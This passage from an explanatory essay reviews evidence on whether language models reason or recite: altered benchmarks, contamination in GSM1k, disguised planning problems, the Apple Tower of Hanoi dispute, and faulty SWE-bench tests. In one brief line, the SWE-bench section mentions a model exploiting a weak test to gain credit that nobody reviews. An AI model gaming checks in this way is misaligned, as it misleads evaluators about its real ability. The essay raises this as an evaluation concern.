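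These falls are too large to be due to chance, but the added sentences may have made some questions ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, tests this explanation. The original questions with irrelevant sentences weren't public, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new sentences for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each sentence was irrelevant, and approved only 117.

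Scores for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell on the full set by about as much as in 2024. On the approved questions they fell by at most 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o in this test was the version available when "GSM-Symbolic" came out, so better training can't explain its small drop on the approved questions. The essay concludes that models had reasonably treated everything in the question as being there for a purpose.

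This probably accounts for part of the original result, but not all of it. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' examples, the question gives current prices, asks what Liam should pay "now", and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off, which is plainly wrong, yet GPT-5.5 rejected a similar sentence about last month's sale price as ambiguous. Letting one language model choose the questions may also have favoured sentences that language models easily ignore. Bowman described the reverse problem, in which questions chosen by weak models made stronger models look worse than they were.

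The approved set is also small. If a model scores about 95% on 117 questions in each version, the standard error of the difference is nearly 3 points if the questions aren't paired across versions, so the test could miss a real fall of 4 or 5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the sentences and approved about three times as many, and the falls in score were still indistinguishable from zero. A panel of people who solved the questions without seeing the intended answers would be a better judge of which ones are ambiguous.

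### Freshly written problems

Researchers can avoid templates by writing new problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems meant to match GSM8K. The researchers kept the set private and used no language models to write it.

They also took more care than most to check that the new problems were equally hard. They discarded some new problems so that the answers would be about the same size as in GSM8K. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time; guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 new ones in the same time. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training predates GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets.

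Some models in the Phi and Mistral families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. With over 1,200 problems in each set, the standard error is at most about 2 points, so chance can't easily explain the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have a larger gap between their scores on the old and new problems (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised the old questions.

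The leading models of 2024, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if its training data included test questions. More careful removal of those questions by developers could also explain the result, but Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had taken this care with only its largest model.

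Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k but still solved over half of them, so memorisation and ability can exist in the same model. Recitation accounted for a small part of Phi-2's score, though a tester who saw only the gap might conclude that the model was reciting answers. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 because they expected school mathematics to be too easy by then to distinguish between new models.

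### Altered rules

A model might solve new problems of a familiar kind by following a procedure that works only under the usual rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the rules of 11 tasks. The researchers asked models to run Python programs in which lists start at 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and find chords on a guitar with one or two strings retuned.

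In the arithmetic task, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9. To add 45 and 38, you first add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 84 instead of the 83 you would get in base 10. Someone who understands carrying can adapt the method to any base.

Wu and colleagues also checked that models understood the new rule. In base 9, for instance, they might ask what number comes after 18. The correct answer is 20, because the digits stop at 8. If a model gives that answer, its later mistakes are more likely to come from the addition. GPT-4 usually passed such checks but still did worse under the new rules on all 11 tasks. On arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect in base 10 to nearly zero in another base.

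The difficulty of the new rules, such as the extra digit in base 11, probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores. All four models that Wu and colleagues tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses, although 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. As with McCoy and colleagues' ciphers, performance depended on how common the task was. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples reduced the gap but didn't close it.

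GPT-4 still did better than guessing on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The models they tested date from early 2023, before reasoning models existed. o1 has since nearly eliminated the performance gap between common and rare ciphers, which is the best hint of what has changed.

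### Disguised vocabulary

Some of the most dramatic results came from planning problems. In Blocksworld, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time to build a particular stack. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested models on 600 such problems with three to five blocks and used a program to check whether each plan would work. They then replaced the familiar words and left the problems otherwise unchanged. In a sample from the paper's first version, "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", and a block that sits on another "craves" it.

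A conventional planning program solves "Mystery Blocksworld", a disguised version of the Blocksworld planning problems, as easily as the original. When the prompt included one solved example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems, 4.3% of the disguised ones, and 2% when random strings replaced the words. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its score on Mystery Blocksworld only to 9%.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the words back. The new words' misleading everyday meanings might have confused GPT-4, but since language models are good at translation, this result is strong evidence that it couldn't combine the translation with the planning.

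Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. No earlier model they tested had reached 5% on the disguised problems without step-by-step prompting or a translation. However, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves.

Newer models have nearly solved the original test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% across four sets of planning problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, without help from a planning program. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and its scores varied widely between the sets.

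Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, therefore used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. In the disguised version, random strings replaced every meaningful name.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
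| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5's score fell by about 15 percentage points on the disguised tasks, or four standard errors on the simple formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by about 4 points, or roughly one standard error, so the drop might be chance. Comparing its results task by task would be more precise. Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, which suggests that they were harder for it even when it solved them.

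Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't seem to have done so well by recognising familiar problems behind the random strings and recalling solutions to similar ones. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld, from their structure, but never the other four. In each group of four, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random strings than with ordinary names.

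Vocabulary still affects how well some models plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed an increasing share of the terms that describe how blocks relate to one another. With the familiar terms, 67.5% of the model's plans were valid, but this fell to 40.0% when all the terms were renamed. The model still attempted every problem, but more of its plans contained badly formed or illegal moves.

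### Rephrased questions

The smallest change is to reword the question. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Mistral and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, on about 300 easy and 300 harder school science questions. Each model answered the original questions and versions that the other model had rephrased, with the answer options unchanged.

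Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points in all four comparisons. Mistral's fall from 84% to 74% on the easy questions is about three standard errors by the simple formula, while its fall from 75% to 69% on the harder ones is less than two. Chance is unlikely to explain such consistent falls across all four comparisons.

Lower scores on rephrased questions could also come from changes in meaning, because Navarro Carranza found that some of the questions had gained or lost information. Suppose a model gets 90% of intact questions right but has to guess among four options when a question has lost essential information. Its chance of answering such a question correctly falls from 90% to 25%. If 9% of the questions were damaged this way, its score would fall by about 6 points even if wording had no effect. Navarro Carranza didn't report how many questions had changed in meaning.

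The test also used compressed versions of both models and didn't let them reason step by step, so it shows little about how stronger models would behave. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a more recent test that applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models largely coped with changes to format and wording but did much worse when a problem had no valid answer, especially when it rested on an impossible premise.

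### When people also do worse

Most people would also be slower and make more mistakes when adding in base 9 than in base 10. Wu and colleagues expect that people would do worse under a time limit but could adapt given enough time to think and check. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested people on Blocksworld and found that people did substantially better than the models. This shows that the ordinary problems were easy for people, but not how much disguising them would have hurt people's performance.

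To find out whether a model is unusually fragile, a tester should compare its fall with the fall for people:

excess fall = (model's original score − model's altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score)

Suppose a model's score falls from 90% to 70%, and people's scores fall from 95% to 80%. The model's fall is only 5 points larger than theirs, and that difference is more uncertain than either fall because it combines the errors in all four scores. GSM1k is more convincing than most of these tests partly because people found its new problems no harder than the old ones, so a model's entire fall is in excess of people's.

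If people's and models' scores fall by the same amount, the result doesn't support the claim that models lack some kind of reasoning that people have. It also doesn't show that both fail for the same reason. A person may lose track of what "feast" and "succumb" stand for, while a model has the definitions in its input throughout. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to use the model. A company whose planning problems are full of unfamiliar part names will get worse plans from it, however well its staff would handle those names.

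### When the gap disappears

A test can miss a gap because it has too few questions. A tester would need about 1,100 independent questions in each version for a drop from 95% to 93% to equal two standard errors, and many published tests use far fewer. A model that gets nearly everything right on both versions may also have a weakness that only harder problems would reveal, as happened when o1-preview was tested on long Blocksworld problems after short ones.

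Altered problems can also become familiar. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so a developer could train a model on thousands of versions of the same 100 problems. A high score on new versions would then show only that the model could fill in new numbers. Private problems such as GSM1k, or new tasks such as those of Corrêa and colleagues, provide better evidence as long as they stay out of training data.

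Even when a model solves new problems, a sceptic can say that it has learned patterns more abstract than particular words. Mirzadeh and colleagues allow for this when they say that models can match abstract reasoning steps. A model might have learned that problems about a total and its parts call for subtraction. But a student who has learned this can solve such problems whatever the numbers and objects are. The more general the patterns, the fewer failures the parrot view predicts, until it makes the same predictions as the claim that the model can reason about such problems.

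Sceptics can still test models with changes that should alter the answer. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues modified 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model o1-preview, which had solved nearly all the ordinary problems, correctly labelled 27% of the modified ones as impossible and produced a complete but useless plan for 54%. A tester who changed only names, numbers and wording would have missed this weakness.

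## When a failed test misjudges the model

Valmeekam and colleagues made some planning problems unsolvable to see whether o1-preview would notice. In June 2025, researchers at Apple also tested models on unsolvable puzzles, apparently by mistake, and marked them wrong for not solving them. The Apple paper set off the best-known dispute over whether a reported failure came from a limit of the model or a fault in the test.

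Such disputes are hard to settle because testers have to infer a model's competence from its performance. The best evidence usually comes from changing the test conditions while still testing the same ability.

### Practice for people but not for models

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", one clause sits inside another. "Are" has to agree with "keys", and "holds" with "man". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 could match each verb to its subject in sentences like this (*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, 2021). They gave each model the start of a sentence and checked whether it gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

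The models almost always got the inner verb right when the sentence left out "near the cabinet", but they did worse when it was included. When the first and third nouns were plural and the second singular, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they preferred the incorrect "hold" to "holds" more than half the time. People had done better than chance on similar sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers fall short in processing nested structure.

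The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian, described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models were given only the start of each sentence.

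Andrew Lampinen tried to make the comparison fairer by putting example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) summarises the results for two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. With two examples, which gave the models less information than people's instructions had contained, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and the version with 70 billion did better than people on almost all the structures. Both improved with eight examples.

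Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so these results don't show that GPT-2 would have passed with examples. But both are transformers, so the transformer design can't be why GPT-2 failed. Examples may help because a model's probabilities reflect how people write, and people often get these verbs wrong. A few correct sentences suggest that the rest of the text will be correct too.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard. Linguists often dismiss people's grammatical errors as slips that don't reflect their competence, but expect nearly perfect scores from a model before crediting it with the same competence. But a model that outscores people may not be processing language as they do. According to one explanation that Lappin describes, models score higher because they have perfect access to everything in the prompt, while people forget the start of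 a long sentence.

### Questions that demand more than the ability

A test can also make irrelevant demands on everyone who takes it. Young children sometimes fail a task because they don't understand the question or can't hold all the information in mind. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

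Hu and Frank tested each ability in a more demanding way and a less demanding way. For grammar, they either asked a model which was more correct, "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs", or simply compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. For reasoning, one question was how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. They either had the model write an answer or compared the probabilities it gave to the right answer, $1.50, and the tempting wrong one, $3.

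Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and smaller models usually gained more from them. The difference in gains between large and small models was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and number-pattern puzzles, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. The Pythia family showed little sign of the effect. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points in its training. Its abilities in number patterns and word prediction showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

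Part of the effect on number patterns may come from guessing. A model that hasn't picked up the pattern can still favour the right option by luck, but it will hardly ever write the right digits that way. Guessing can't explain the word-prediction result, because there Hu and Frank measured only the probability of the correct word. They also note that multiple-choice tests aren't always less demanding than written ones, citing a study in which models did better when writing answers than when choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

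Hu and Frank distinguish reducing a test's side demands from making the test easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetic. Turning the sums into a story adds a side demand, which is reading. The story interferes with a test of whether a model can add, but a shop that wants a chatbot to work out customers' bills needs a model that can both read and add.

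### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined whether reasoning models can reason in a general way. They distrusted mathematics benchmarks because of contamination, so they chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and used a program to check every move.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters swap ends of a line by sliding or jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld.

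Shojaee and colleagues took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without reasoning training. They let these models write up to 64,000 tokens. Reasoning gave little or no advantage on the smallest puzzles and a clear advantage on medium ones. On the largest, every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

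Two other findings suggested that the collapse wasn't just a matter of harder puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Models also failed at about the same size even when the prompt included a procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models don't develop general reasoning abilities beyond a certain complexity.

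According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), some critics of AI went much further and treated the results as conclusive evidence that reasoning models are "mere stochastic parrots".

### Output limits and impossible crossings

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which appeared within days, Lawsen (2025) argued that several of the failures came from the test. The most damaging objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs of actors and agents when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had used such a boat for these larger groups and scored every model as failing.

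Lawsen's other main objection was that the answers were too long for the token limit. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models had also stopped early, writing that they did so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens.

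Lawsen's comment had its own faults. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it, Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm conclusions, and a later version corrects errors in the token calculations. Marcus dismissed it as "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the point about the boat was correct. Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs from a revised version of their paper.

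They maintained that the main results held. Models began to fail Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight discs, and eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. The first illegal move typically came around move 40. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that needs only 11 crossings. So the token limit and the impossible puzzles can't explain most of the collapse. Models may still have cut some answers short, as Lawsen suggested, but that wouldn't explain illegal moves.

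Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choices caused the failures. They set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose the most probable token, and it still failed, slightly earlier than before. It solved no eight-disc puzzles this way, compared with 18.2% when it drew tokens at random.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends the paper against several other objections. He accepts that long answers were a problem for the largest puzzles, but not for those with eight discs. He is unimpressed by Lawsen's programs because a model could have copied a standard solution from the web without understanding it. Shojaee and colleagues similarly compare a model that uses code to a student who uses software in a calculus exam.

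This is a reasonable objection to Lawsen's evidence, since Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise, but it also applies to the original test. If a model can recite the program, the puzzle is a poor measure of problem-solving, because it mostly tests whether the model can carry out a memorized solution without error.

### The arithmetic of long answers

With n discs, Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution is

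P(perfect) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Discs | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would usually solve the puzzle with eight discs and almost always fail with 12, although its grasp of the puzzle hadn't changed. So a score that falls as answers get longer doesn't, by itself, show that a model lacks a method. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model completes at least half the time, which is about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%, so when accuracy is already high, a small gain makes much longer tasks possible.

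Someone who needs 1,023 correct moves still can't use a list with an error in it, whatever the cause. The arithmetic also doesn't explain Apple's results very well. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it should have solved only 73% of the five-disc puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. With 12 discs it went wrong before move 50. Its error rate must have been higher on larger puzzles, even near the start.

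Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits badly. They propose that a transformer makes small errors in how much weight it gives to each earlier token. As the text gets longer, these errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In one simple case, their formula for the accuracy on a task of length c becomes

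accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% for 100 moves would give 80% for 50 and 40% for 200. Raju and Netrapalli's curve stays high for longer and then drops faster, much like the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported.

### Carrying out a plan

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They relabelled the discs in Tower of Hanoi at random, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed on long answers, along the predicted curve. They attribute the collapse to an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

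A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling scores, so this is only supporting evidence. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only when the prompt told the model exactly how to add. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would be a real inconsistency of the kind Shojaee and colleagues complained about.

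Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of reaching step 15 without a mistake.

Part of the reason was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Later answers got worse when Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation, and improved when they corrected the earlier totals. One might expect this of a next-word predictor, since a text with many errors is likely to contain more. Models that wrote out their reasoning didn't have this problem. In a harder version that required them to do many steps in one reply, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet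 managed 432.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by having each call to a language model handle a single move. The system discarded suspicious replies and took votes among the rest until one answer was far enough ahead. The models could evidently make individual moves reliably, but the system's designers had worked out how to divide the task and catch errors.

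Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used longer pieces and no voting. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and ran ten trials for each number of discs. It still failed consistently at around eight discs. They take this as evidence of a limit on reasoning, because no single answer was long. The short answers do rule out the token limit as the cause, but errors could still accumulate, since one bad move in any piece spoiled the whole solution. Two copies of the model working together did even worse. They often moved discs back and forth legally without getting any closer to the goal, which looks more like a failure to plan than an isolated mistake.

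On River Crossing, the same researchers used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That puzzle is long but simple, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and the pattern can repeat until everyone is over. The model had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. But it had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the 11-crossing puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed, so that failure was not general to reasoning models.

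Most of these researchers agree that the models they tested couldn't write out long solutions reliably. They disagree about whether to call this a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues count following a known procedure as part of reasoning, whereas Sinha and colleagues separate deciding what to do from doing it. A tester can avoid much of the argument by recording where a model goes wrong. *LEAD* (2026), a study of Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, does this by asking for the resulting position after every move. A tester can then distinguish a model that picks the wrong disc from one that picks the right disc but records its new position wrongly.

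### When the answer key is wrong

A correct answer can fail if the scoring is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public Python projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after people had checked the problems, and developers widely used it to compare new models.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features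 unrelated to the problem.

That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every solution that differed from the original fix, a model that solved all 500 problems in its own way would score about 84%, only slightly above the top score at the time. The audited problems weren't a random sample, so the whole benchmark could contain more faulty tests.

OpenAI also found contamination. Leading models could reproduce the exact fixes for some problems, which suggests that those fixes were in their training data. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix will use the right hidden function name, while a model that works out its own solution is unlikely to guess it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the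 benchmark on new models, now labels it "Flawed".

As models improve, errors in a test's answer key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. On a test of 100 questions with four wrong answers in the key, a model that solves half the questions will get about 52 marked wrong, and only two of those will be correct answers. A model that solves 98% will get about six marked wrong, and about four of those will be correct.

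Checking only the failures, however, biases the score in the model's favor. A model that makes the same mistake as the answer key, or exploits a weak test, gets credit that nobody reviews. Auditors should therefore check a sample of the passes too.

### What to report with a failure

Readers need to know that the task was possible and the scoring sound before they can take a failure as evidence that a model lacks an ability. They also need to know the conditions of the failure, starting with the exact prompt, including any worked examples and the required format. Hu and Frank recommend that researchers state what a test demands besides the ability they want to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that can't answer in the required format when asked about someone's false belief, but still gives the right answer a higher probability.

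A test report should list the tools the model could use. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model is shown how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as a sign that the models couldn't reason by analogy, while others replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which models did badly without a program to help. Running the test with and without such a program would help separate the two explanations.

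Testers should also report how many times the model tried and how often it succeeded. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, and one that fails all 25 could have a rate as high as 11%. A model that succeeds one time in five is too unreliable for most customers, but it will solve a problem at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, which matters when testing whether it could help an attacker who can keep trying.

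The report should also state the token budget and whether the model ran out of tokens or stopped on its own. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that repeats its internal calculations before it answers. After a few repetitions it filled a gap in a sentence with the wrong word, but after more it ranked the right one higher. A tester who had allowed only a few repetitions would have blamed the model for a limit set by the test.

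Readers also need the exact model version and the test date, because later writers may otherwise cite the result as a fact about all language models.

Whether a test needs a human baseline depends on the claim. Marcus argues that human failures don't excuse a machine's, because we build computers to do what we can't. That is fair if the question is whether to rely on a model, since its error rate is enough to decide that. But showing that a model lacks a kind of reasoning that people have requires testing people under the same conditions. Shojaee and colleagues report no such test. For Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, people would have to write out all 255 moves without touching a disc, and a single illegal move would count as failure.

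## Can pattern completion be tested directly?

When a model passes a fair test with a correct answer key, a sceptic can still reply that it completed a pattern more abstract than those the test ruled out. The sceptic's definition of "pattern" determines whether any result could count against that reply.

### Two versions of the hypothesis

In the strong version of the pattern-completion view, a model's answers come only from surface co-occurrence, meaning which tokens tend to follow or appear near which others, and from simple regularities of spelling and word order. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes this as "a long list of correlations" that doesn't reflect the process behind the text. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) similarly defines surface statistics as correlations between tokens that have nothing to do with that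 process. In the weak version, the answers come from some regularity that the model learned in training, however abstract.

The strong version, which says a model has only surface statistics, makes predictions that could prove false. If the right answer to a task looks like nothing in the training text, and familiar word statistics favour a wrong answer, the model should give the wrong one. The weak version, which counts any regularity as a pattern, rules out nothing, because multiplication and the rules of chess are regularities too. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, accept that if patterns at any level count, essentially everything their models did was pattern matching.

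Suppose a model limited to surface statistics would solve a task once in a thousand attempts, while a model that can apply new rules would solve it one time in five. A success then multiplies the odds of rule-following over surface statistics by 200. Someone who holds the weak version also expects success one time in five, since applying a rule counts as completing a pattern, so the same success doesn't change the odds between the weak version and rule-following. The weak version may well be true, but it doesn't help a tester choose what to try next.

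Both versions differ from Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, since a system could follow abstract rules and still lack meaning as they define it.

### Instructions that oppose familiar text

Most altered benchmark problems keep ordinary words and formats, so surface statistics may still help models solve them. Zimmerman and colleagues tried to remove that help by describing invented languages to models and asking them to write in them, without giving any sample output. They tested GPT-4o, an instruction-trained version of OLMo 2, the base model of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. They count these as five models, although the two Qwen3 modes use the same network. Each model gave 50 answers for each rule.

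The simplest experiment used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD. One prompt said that the words of a new language consist of these pairs and asked for a story in that language. A second prompt gave the same list but asked for a story in English. A third asked for a story without mentioning the list. The experiment measured the share of letter pairs in each answer that came from the list.

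| Model | Median share when told to use the pairs | When only shown them | With no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 62.9% | 2.1% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 | 70.7% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 39.6% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3, base model | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for OLMo 2 and for Qwen3 with reasoning on leave out text that wasn't part of the story, such as written reasoning. With that text included, the gap for Qwen3 with reasoning on was much smaller, 7.6% against 3.0%, because its reasoning was in English.

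If models only echoed unusual strings from the prompt, the two prompts containing the list should have produced similar shares. But for GPT-4o, every story in the invented language had a higher share than every English story. This rules out simple echoing, but a fairly shallow cue could still explain the difference, since one prompt ends with a request for a story in English, and in ordinary text English usually follows such a request. The measure also doesn't assess whether the story makes sense, so a meaningless string of listed pairs could score as well as a real story.

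In the second experiment, the models had to write English stories in which every verb had an irrelevant second verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside it. A stricter prompt added that the two verbs should be unrelated and that the extra one should feel random. In every model, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the stricter prompt. This result is harder to explain by co-occurrence, because verbs that appear close together in English are usually related. A program with a table of co-occurring words could pick unrelated verbs, but it would need a further instruction to pick words that rarely appear together.

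The hardest task was to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language of digits and punctuation. The prompt spelled out about 17 rules in words. Zero stands for a space, eight for "cat" and nine for "to be". Three is a pronoun, a five after it makes it female, and a four makes it possessive, so "her" is 354. "Mother's" is 756, from a seven for a parent, a five for female and a six for possession. A five also marks the past tense, so "was" is 95. "Her mother's cat was" therefore becomes

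354 0 756 0 8 0 95, or 354075608095

The correct answer shares no characters with the prompt, so a model can't produce it by copying. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning on had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had 0. Qwen3 with reasoning on occasionally produced a translation that matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues also came close to running the strong hypothesis as a program. They used a tool that finds the longest ending of a prompt that also occurs in a huge collection of text, then predicts whatever came next there. They tested 12 versions of their translation prompts on eight collections. Only one version led to a correct token in any collection, and none did when the order of the answer counted. A fairer test would use a program that could also copy from the prompt and skip over words, and the collections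 aren't the private training data of GPT-4o or Qwen3. Even so, it is hard to see how a program of this kind could assemble 354075608095.

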